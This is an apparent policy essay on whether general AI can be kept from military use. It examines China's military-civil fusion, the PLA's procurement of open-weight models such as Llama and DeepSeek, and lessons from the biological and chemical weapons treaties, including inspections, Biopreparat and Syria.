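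Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a closed version in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be a highly secure facility and the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A ban on military use would keep a great deal from militaries, since nobody else could lawfully catch up, but the consortium's members would give up just as much by honouring it. The consortium would also lack the checks that come from competition, which is Forethought's objection to a single Western project. A treaty is harder to reverse than one government's policy, but the country hosting the computers could still seize them.

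An international project can also keep to its purpose while its technology ends up in weapons elsewhere. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco to enrich uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. Urenco continued to make fuel for civilian reactors. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years of engineering to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, whereas someone who stole an AGI's weights would mainly need computers to run them on.

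## China's military-civil fusion

China's leaders have spent decades trying to bring civilian and military work closer together, while CERN and the German universities with civil clauses tried to keep their research away from armies. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the state joins civilian and military research, industry and procurement wherever it can. Some people conclude that keeping general AI apart from military use is hopeless, because a country that doesn't try will gain an advantage over those that do. The policy may also be evidence that civilian technology reaches an army only with a lot of help, since governments don't usually need a national campaign for something that happens by itself.

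### From Mao to the 2017 commission

Mao Zedong's government had a policy of "military-civil combination", according to FDD (2021), an American think tank that wants the United States to take countermeasures. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping turned the policy toward the economy by encouraging state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. The term "military-civil fusion" dates from the late 1990s, and the Communist Party formally adopted it in 2007 under Hu Jintao.

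Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in March 2015, when he called on the country to "deeply implement" it and so strengthen the military. QOSHE's *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article from The Diplomat, reports that the party created a central commission for fusion in 2017, with Xi as its first director, and then similar commissions in all the provinces. Deng had wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy, and Xi also wants civilian companies and universities to help the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

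The state has several tools for this:

- Procurement. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, describe how the PLA moved tenders online, published lists of the equipment it needs and set pricing rules for civilian contractors.
- Money. By 2022 the government had set up more than 30 industrial bases that offer tax breaks and subsidies to civilian firms entering the defense business. Provincial governments also invest directly. Two of them put money into Sichuan Tengden, a private drone maker founded in 2016, which later sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force.
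- Joint laboratories. In 2016 a national marine laboratory in Qingdao and the navy's submarine academy founded one that has fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines.
- Shared standards. A government committee that writes standards for humanoid robots includes robot companies, military-linked universities and part of a state defense conglomerate, according to Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*.

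People disagree most about a fifth tool, legal duties. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". China's published laws are broad, but they don't clearly go that far. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources during a mobilisation for war. A draft law specifically on fusion has circulated since 2018, but the government has never published it.

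In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials often treated fusion as already achieved when much of it was still an ambition. But Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US commission that the policy was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States.

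### What is in force now

The phrase "military-civil fusion" has almost disappeared from China's main public documents. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and it does not appear in the five-year plans of 2021 and March 2026. An article in The Diplomat argues that Beijing hid the policy because it had become a liability. In 2020 the first Trump administration cited fusion when it restricted visas for some Chinese students and investment in some Chinese companies.

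There is good evidence that the policy survived. The party's charter still listed fusion among its national strategies after the 2022 revision, and at least some provincial fusion offices were still operating in 2025. The laboratory in Qingdao removed "fusion" from its name but continued its work.

But the policy has also changed. In *Back to the Future*, Cheung (2025) describes a successor called "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", which he considers bigger and broader than fusion. It also covers strategic reserves, infrastructure and supply chains, and Xi first discussed it publicly in March 2023. Cheung quotes a PLA scholar as saying that the central fusion commission is responsible for designing and supervising it. Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* reports that the 2026 plan devotes a chapter to it and that the government has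 issued new rules to make officials comply. The old institutions therefore work under a wider strategy, although very little is public about their daily work.

### From an open model to a military tender

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. They retrained the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help with intelligence work. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) describes the aim as better command and control of weapons systems, but the Chinese researchers presented help with command decisions as something to explore later. Meta said its policy prohibited any use by the PLA, but it had no practical way to enforce this because it had already published the weights.

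The project is good evidence that the PLA could easily get hold of an American model, but not that the result was useful, since 100,000 records is a small dataset for this purpose and the model was already out of date.

Chinese developers soon made better open-weight models. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which could compete with leading American models on many tests. That March, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a system to train its staff in cyber operations. The system had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and be capable of "intelligent attack", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

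The route from DeepSeek to a military user looks roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek publishes a model's weights.
2. A military unit posts a notice describing the system it wants.
3. Companies bid. For classified work they need a security clearance.
4. The winner installs the model on computers the military accepts. These often have Chinese chips, so that the unit doesn't depend on foreign hardware.
5. The company connects the model to the unit's data and software, and the unit tests it.

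Once DeepSeek has released a model, other companies can build military tools on it without DeepSeek's help. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found that private companies rather than state-owned ones had won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek's models. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with a clearance for classified projects, whose machines run mainly on Huawei's chips. Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms may react faster to new technology.

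Cheung and Lau found only dozens of tenders that called for DeepSeek's models over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. According to Taiwan News (2025), Reuters counted about a dozen in 2025. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau's organisation had seen. Neither count would include secret tenders.

A tender also shows only what a unit wants to buy. Some people in the defense industry already use DeepSeek, including a senior designer of China's carrier-based fighters, who said in 2025 that his team was using it for aeronautical research. PLA experts disagree about using it in combat. One paper claimed that a DeepSeek model was small enough to run on a drone, while researchers at the army's artillery academy thought R1 was much too large for that. Others reported erratic delays and overly aggressive proposals for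 attacking targets.

### Who wins the military's AI contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a much broader dataset of 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers searched the notices for keywords and had an OpenAI model judge each one, and a person decided whenever the two methods disagreed. "AI-related" here covers drones, virtual reality and data processing as well as language models.

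In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations:

| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
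| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the study's averages. On that basis, companies reporting no state ownership won about 48 per cent of these contracts but 26 per cent of the known value, while state-owned companies won 63 per cent of the value. Another 14 per cent (about) of the contracts went to universities and institutes outside the two groups that have long done most of the PLA's academic research. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of military ties rates as low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate.

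The share of truly civilian suppliers is probably lower than this. The researchers had to rely on companies' own disclosures, and Liao and Arostegui point out that many supposedly private defense firms are in practice subsidiaries of state conglomerates. The most successful "nontraditional" supplier, iFlytek Digital, also has roots in state work, having split off from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that played a key part in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

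The data also leave out secret contracts, which may well include the most important weapons. The notices that give a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether fusion brought in the private firms. Two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010, when both the policy and China's whole technology industry were growing.

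### Whether the transfer is automatic

Sun makes the strongest case that a Chinese company will end up helping the military whatever it intends. In October 2022 Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, and five other companies pledged not to weaponise their machines. Two years later, Chinese state television showed Unitree's robot dogs carrying assault rifles in exercises with Cambodia. Unitree said it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had modified the robots. Sun thinks this is more or less true.

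In Sun's account, Unitree moved closer to the military through steps that each made commercial sense, without anyone having to order it to. The government named it a promising small company, which brought tax breaks and easier financing. Nearly 30 Chinese universities bought its robots, and one recorded that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree's founder later became a vice chair of the humanoid robot standards committee.

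Sun has stronger evidence that the pledge failed than that military-civil fusion caused the failure. Unitree's consumer robots are sold on Amazon, so an army could buy some and fit rifles to them without any fusion policy. Many countries, including the United States, give technology companies tax breaks. Sun also argues that militarisation is the default for every successful Chinese firm in a strategic industry, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one company.

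Liao and Arostegui find a much less efficient system. Ten state-owned conglomerates dominate the defense industry, and their executives hold high party rank, which gives them influence over the officials who buy from them. Private firms face complicated licensing, strict secrecy rules and weak protection for their inventions. By 2019 the government had approved only about 2,000 civilian firms as defense suppliers, though the number has grown since. The PLA also lacks experts to supervise its contractors. By 2022 about 80 per cent of the people doing this work were civilians on contract, many of whom did not properly understand military security procedures.

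The PLA barred 100 Trust, the company with the large DeepSeek contract, from its procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents, according to another article carried by QOSHE. The article describes such violations as common.

The PLA has trouble with data as well. Sam Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers, reviewed articles by Chinese defense experts in 2024 and found that many doubted the military's ability to collect, manage and share the data that AI needs. Xi's goals for 2027 include better sharing of resources between the military and civilian sectors, which suggests he was dissatisfied with progress on this after a decade in power. The Jamestown Foundation takes the return of old policies in the 2026 plan as a sign that earlier reforms had limited effect.

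How much the military needs fusion policy to obtain a civilian technology depends on the technology. A private drone maker needed investors, licences and a willing customer before it could supply a combat aircraft, while an open-weight model can be transferred with almost no help. A military unit was asking for DeepSeek by name within about two months of R1's release. For such models, the inevitability argument's claim about access holds even without a fusion policy, as was already clear from Llama. Integrating these models still requires cleared companies, secure computers and usable data, and years of fusion policy probably helped with that. The policy would also matter more if China's best models were closed, because the PLA would then need their developers to cooperate.

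### What a company can refuse

The Chinese and American systems are more alike than the name "fusion" suggests. China's foreign ministry has defended the policy as normal international practice, and the United States also subsidises research, funds start-ups with military uses and buys commercial AI. Bowne found that American procurement law was one of the main obstacles to attracting AI companies, and Liao and Arostegui found that licensing and secrecy rules keep Chinese firms out of military work. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, and private Chinese companies have probably had similar experiences.

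Companies in both countries can decline to bid. The PLA seems to have little need to force anyone to bid, because 3,789 organisations competed for its AI contracts in the CSET data. A public contract can lead to more profitable secret ones, and registered suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation.

Some American companies have openly refused military work. Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract, and it remained one of the largest companies in the world. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost its military business, and sued, winning in one court and losing in another. There is no well-known case of a Chinese AI company publicly refusing the PLA and then challenging the government in court, and a Chinese executive would have good reason not to try. In 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, the authorities stopped Ant Group,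 the payments company he had founded, from going public in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. With this much power over companies, the government may rarely need to invoke a legal duty to help the army.

The difference also affects what outsiders can learn. OpenAI publicly disputed what its Pentagon contract said, and Anthropic's lawsuit put details of Claude's classified deployment in the public record. When Reuters asked about military use of DeepSeek's models, neither the company nor the Chinese defense ministry replied.

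A company's right to refuse military work protects its principles better than it limits what the military can do. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, and the PLA can use DeepSeek's published models whether or not DeepSeek approves. Meta, an American company free to object, could not keep Llama from the PLA either. Days after Reuters reported this, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, a use its policy had forbidden.

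### Whether rivals have to copy it

Some Americans think fusion leaves the United States no choice but to bring its own AI companies closer to the military. The CSET researchers make a moderate version of this argument. Their companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the researchers want the Pentagon to build closer relationships with leading AI companies and avoid "dramatic public confrontations" like the one with Anthropic.

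A military can reasonably worry when a rival asks for AI that can find targets, but that doesn't mean the United States has to adopt fusion. The Pentagon already has leading models on its classified networks without a party commission or a general duty to share technology. Its four awards of July 2025 could be worth a total of $800 million, more than all the priced contracts in the CSET data. This comparison doesn't establish which country spends more, because the American figure is a maximum and the Chinese one omits secret work. But it does suggest that a country can buy a great deal of military AI from companies that are free to refuse. Sun, who is much more impressed by the Chinese system, also thinks that a democracy neither can nor should copy it.

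Fusion can still push the United States toward military AI if American officials believe fusion works. Cheung traces part of China's own recent preparation for war to the economic sanctions the United States began to impose in 2018. China responded by reducing its dependence on foreign technology, and in the early 2020s Xi began to stress preparing the civilian economy for conflict. American officials can now cite those preparations as a reason for further restrictions, even if many of the programs work badly.

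## What the biological and chemical weapons treaties show

Rival states have twice agreed to give up a whole class of weapons while keeping the science behind it. This matters for general AI because rivalry with China is the reason Americans most often give for bringing it into the military. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997. Nearly every country has joined both. These treaties are the best precedent for keeping general AI while renouncing some or all of its military uses.

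### Banning a purpose

The biological and chemical weapons treaties both rely on a general purpose criterion, which bans substances based on their intended use. A list of forbidden substances would work badly for either treaty, because many poisons have peaceful uses and chemists can invent poisons that aren't on the list.

Article I of the BWC forbids members to develop, make, stockpile or keep germs and toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". For example, a vaccine laboratory can easily justify a few vials of anthrax but would struggle to justify a tonne. The article separately bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. Article II of the CWC counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose.

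Chlorine is on none of the CWC's lists. Waterworks use it to kill bacteria and factories use it to make plastics, but under the treaty it becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it in a shell to choke people. In 2020 the council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the CWC, applied this rule to Syria. It told Syria to declare its sarin, a nerve agent, and any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention", according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). This wording excluded the chlorine in Syria's waterworks.

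The criterion also covers poisons that nobody had thought of as weapons. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. The toxin comes from a South American frog, and laboratories have made it since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. The head of the OPCW replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it is natural or made in a laboratory.

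Neither treaty bars armies from using the science it covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, so an army can have explosives and even poisonous rocket fuel. It also lets police use tear gas on rioters but bans the gas as a method of warfare. The treaties are therefore a precedent for limiting weapons use, but a poor one for an AI developer that wants no military customers at all.

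### How inspectors check the chemical treaty

Every member has to declare its relevant chemicals and plants each year, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) explains. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Inspectors then visit plants to compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and they can take samples. In 2025 they made 200 of these visits in 39 countries:

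| Category | What it covers | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with few peaceful uses | Sarin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics or as a poison gas | 10 |
| Other plants | Plants that could switch to making weapons agents | Some pesticide factories | 130 |

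A member state may keep up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for example to test gas masks. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look first, but the ban covers much more than the chemicals listed in them. Almost two-thirds of the inspectors' 2025 visits were to plants that make none of the listed chemicals in amounts above the treaty's thresholds.

Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so inspectors don't visit most of them in a given year. The OPCW was making 241 industry inspections a year in 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine. It plans to return to that number in 2027, but warned in March that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing even the 210 planned for 2026. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. None did so in the treaty's first quarter-century, perhaps because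 an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand in return.

Inspectors also watched states destroy their old weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles. On July 7, 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin (NACWC, India's authority for the treaty). By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). The United States finished 16 years after its original deadline because destroying nerve agent safely near American towns was slow and expensive.

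Some weapons remain even when a state cooperates. Japan left chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far.

### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has nothing like this system. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Members have been supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year since 1987, but many don't.

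From 1995 to 2001 the BWC Ad Hoc Group tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected violations. The draft grew to hundreds of pages. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected it. American officials argued that the inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat but would expose drug companies' trade secrets and the country's biological defenses. That December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. Members haven't resumed negotiations on a full protocol since.

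The American objection had technical merit. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and its operators can clean it before inspectors arrive. A small weapons program needs little space and no rare material such as enriched uranium.

But inspectors with stronger powers had already found one such program. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient broth used to grow bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq couldn't account for much of it and admitted in July 1995 to having had an offensive program. The quantity had exposed the program, as the wording of Article I would suggest. However, Iraq had little choice about admitting inspectors because it had just lost a war, and no great power would accept inspections that intrusive.

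In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, partly by reconsidering verification. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on two new bodies, one to advise on scientific developments and one to help members cooperate, but it failed to reach the required consensus. It was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. There is no sign that it has produced an inspection system. The next full review of the treaty is due in 2027, according to a UN leaflet, *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to verify the treaty with AI, but he didn't explain how that would work.

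### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositary governments and its worst violator. In 1973 and 1974, soon after signing the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

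Other governments had some warning. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The outside world learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Russia then agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories.

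Biopreparat is the most worrying case for general AI in the history of either treaty. It had a civilian charter, and much of its staff did real civilian research, but it still made weapons because the government that wrote the charter also ordered them. A national AGI project under a civilian agency would have the same weakness if outsiders couldn't inspect it.

Alibek's account also helps explain why the Soviet Union cheated. He recalled that he and his colleagues didn't believe the Americans had given up their own program. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had.

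### Syria

Syria tested the CWC, the treaty that has inspectors. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. CNN (2016) reported that all the declared weapons had been destroyed by January 2016.

The declaration was false. By October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The air force also kept using chemical weapons. In January 2026 investigators said they had reasonable grounds to believe that one of its helicopters had dropped a pressurised cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

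Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now believes more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the inspectors verified in August that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed.

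Some of the evidence is disappearing even though Syria's government is cooperating. When inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Russia, which supported Assad, questions the findings and told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", as Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports.

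The OPCW (2025) says that Assad's officials tried to mislead it "continuously, but unsuccessfully". That is partly right, since the inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. But knowing the declaration was false didn't lead them to the bombs or stop the attacks. In 2021, members punished Syria by suspending some of its rights under the treaty, including its vote. Still, Syria lost the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared, which probably spared many lives.

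### Poisonings and defensive research

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody smeared Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation, which Russia denies. Novichok agents weren't on the schedules until members added them in 2019, but the general purpose criterion already banned their use as weapons.

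Walker (2021) counts similar assassination attempts in Malaysia and Russia. Such attacks need only grams of poison, so a treaty designed to find tonnes can do little about them. However, none of these countries has openly resumed arming its troops with nerve agent, so the poisonings are weak evidence that the main ban is failing.

The limits of defensive research are harder to settle. Both treaties allow work on protection, and testing a vaccine or a filter may require making the agent it protects against. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy. The Pentagon also planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines, because Russian scientists had reported creating one.

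American officials said all this was defensive and lawful. Critics answered that Article I makes an exception for germs held for protection, but none for the weapons that deliver them. The critics have the better reading of the text if the copy counted as a weapon, which is doubtful because it had no fuse. Either way, another government that found such a factory could reasonably have taken it for part of a weapons program. Biodefense work also carries a risk of misuse by insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, though he died before he could be tried.

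### Why most states gave up the weapons

Despite these violations, no country now openly has a biological weapons program. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have secret ones, and The News International notes that some states probably keep hidden chemical stocks too. Banning the weapons didn't require anyone to hold back civilian chemistry or biology, and both have done very well. The world's chemical companies sell more than €5 trillion of products a year, and biologists developed vaccines against Covid-19 in less than a year.

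The main reason may be that the strongest states didn't much want these weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, before any treaty required it, and limited American research to defense. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and according to Nixon's speechwriter William Safire, the president thought he would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one.

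Nixon's advisers also worried that because biological weapons are cheap, American research could show poorer states how to threaten the United States. Nixon gave up little by renouncing them, and doing so drew some attention away from criticism of the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

American tests over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people across a very large area. The United States could still give up biological weapons easily because it had other ways to do the same damage. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and still wanted biological ones, so having a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint.

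Chemical weapons followed a similar pattern. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and by the late 1980s the American and Soviet stockpiles were old and expensive to guard. The two governments agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them. Iraq's gassing of Iranian soldiers and of Kurdish civilians at Halabja had by then given every government a reason to fear its neighbours' chemical weapons. The chemical industry helped to work out inspection rules it could accept. In Syria, Assad kept his chemical weapons because they were useful against rebels and civilians who had no masks.

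Moral revulsion probably helped as well. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both kinds of weapon after the gas attacks of the First World War, and today even governments that use poison deny it. The revulsion is hard to separate from military value, because people find it easier to condemn a weapon their own army can do without.

The record fits a mix of the capability and purpose hypotheses. Most states have obeyed these bans for decades although they could easily make the weapons, and the worst violators were governments that thought they had a lot to gain.

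### Applying the conditions to general AI

Four conditions seem to have helped the treaties: a distinct forbidden product, another way to do the weapon's job, moral stigma, and some way to check. They don't all have to hold completely, since the BWC has survived with hardly any way to check. General AI meets them to very different degrees depending on what a treaty would ban:

| Condition | Chemical and biological weapons | All military use of general AI | AI-designed pathogens | AI control of nuclear launch |
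| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct product | Yes, a filled weapon or a stock nobody can explain | No | Yes, once somebody makes the pathogen | Mostly, the launch decision |
| Substitute | Yes | People, at a growing disadvantage | Yes, other weapons | Yes, a human decision |
| Stigma | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Way to check | Good for declared chemical sites, poor for biology | Poor | Poor | Poor |

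*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI more broadly with the technologies covered by earlier arms control. It finds AI harder to control on all eight points it considers, including military value, verification and the cost of entry. Its central claim is that "stopping military AI requires stopping economic AI", because the two are the same technology.

A treaty can ban the military use of a technology without banning its civilian use, even when the technology is the same in both. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chlorine in shells but allows the identical chemical in waterworks. A treaty could apply the same general purpose criterion to AI and ban a model only when someone holds it for a forbidden use, though drafting that rule would be easier than putting it into practice.

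Evidence of purpose is hard to find for AI. Under the older treaties, the amount of a substance often provides it, as Iraq's growth medium did. But a data centre that answers a million translation requests a day could use the same amount of computing whether it serves hospitals or a spy agency. The closest AI equivalent to a chemical shell is the equipment around the model, such as software that sends a target to an aircraft. A treaty could ban some of that equipment, much as Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans delivery systems separately from germs. But most of the equipment is software on classified networks, and states would be even less willing to open those to foreign inspectors than drug factories.

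A ban on all military use fails the other tests as well. An army could go back to having people do its translation and planning, but it would fall further behind a rival's army each time the models improved. The ban would also have little stigma to build on, since the Pentagon advertises how many of its staff use AI every day. And it would be much broader than the chemical treaty, which let armies keep every use of chemistry except poisoning people.

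A ban on AI-designed pathogens as weapons is much more promising, and most of it already exists. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, and a germ made for use as a weapon has no peaceful justification, whether a person or an AI designed it. Article IV also requires each member to prevent anyone in its territory from developing biological weapons, which arguably obliges governments to stop AI companies from knowingly helping to develop them. The Ploughshares Monitor points out that existing controls on chemical weapons would still limit anyone who tried to make the 40,000 molecules that a drug-discovery model proposed. The OPCW has set up a working group on AI, whose report covers automated laboratories and programs that predict what a molecule will do.

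AI could also change the calculation that made these weapons easy to renounce. If a model helped someone design a germ that spread only where its makers wanted, that would remove one of the main military objections to biological weapons. Nobody is known to have done this, and it may be impossible because germs mutate. But if AI makes such weapons cheaper, powerful states will have even more reason than Nixon had to keep them out of everyone's hands. Either change would make the BWC's lack of inspections more dangerous.

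AI control of nuclear launch meets three of the conditions fairly well. A launch decision is a distinct act, a person can make it instead, and hardly anyone defends leaving it to a machine. Outsiders can't check a rival's command system, but this may matter less than it did for biological weapons. A leader who lets a computer decide gives up personal control over the most important choice a government can make, and gains only a few minutes. Most leaders would therefore have a reason to comply with a ban even if they suspected a rival of cheating.

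The exception is a leader who fears being killed before giving the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this case. If it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, who still had to decide. Submarines that can survive an attack and retaliate later meet the same need without automation, so states that have them have less to gain from an automatic system.

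A launch ban would also not stop AI from influencing the decision to launch. A president may have only a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI produced the warning and recommended a response, the president would still decide, but would have almost no time to check whether the AI was wrong.

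## Whether a rival can tell a civilian program from a military one

Ken Alibek and his colleagues at Biopreparat didn't believe that the United States had given up biological weapons. Rivals could likewise doubt a government that kept its AGI project civilian. If they couldn't tell that the separation was real, they might build military AI that they otherwise wouldn't have built.

### Why states can limit some technologies and not others

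Nearly every weapon technology has civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit some of these technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how fast a state can turn one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

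Inspectors have to look closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. If the technology is also highly integrated, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check for armed drones might also learn the weak points of the army's other drones, or how a company builds its power systems.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
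| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Agreements are easiest: long-range missiles since 1970 | States watch from a distance or restrict inspections: warships, combat aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | States accept intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | Agreements mostly fail: cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006 |

A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their ballistic missile forces. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

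Civilian and military spacecraft had become harder to tell apart by the late 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections might expose too much about American military and civilian spacecraft.

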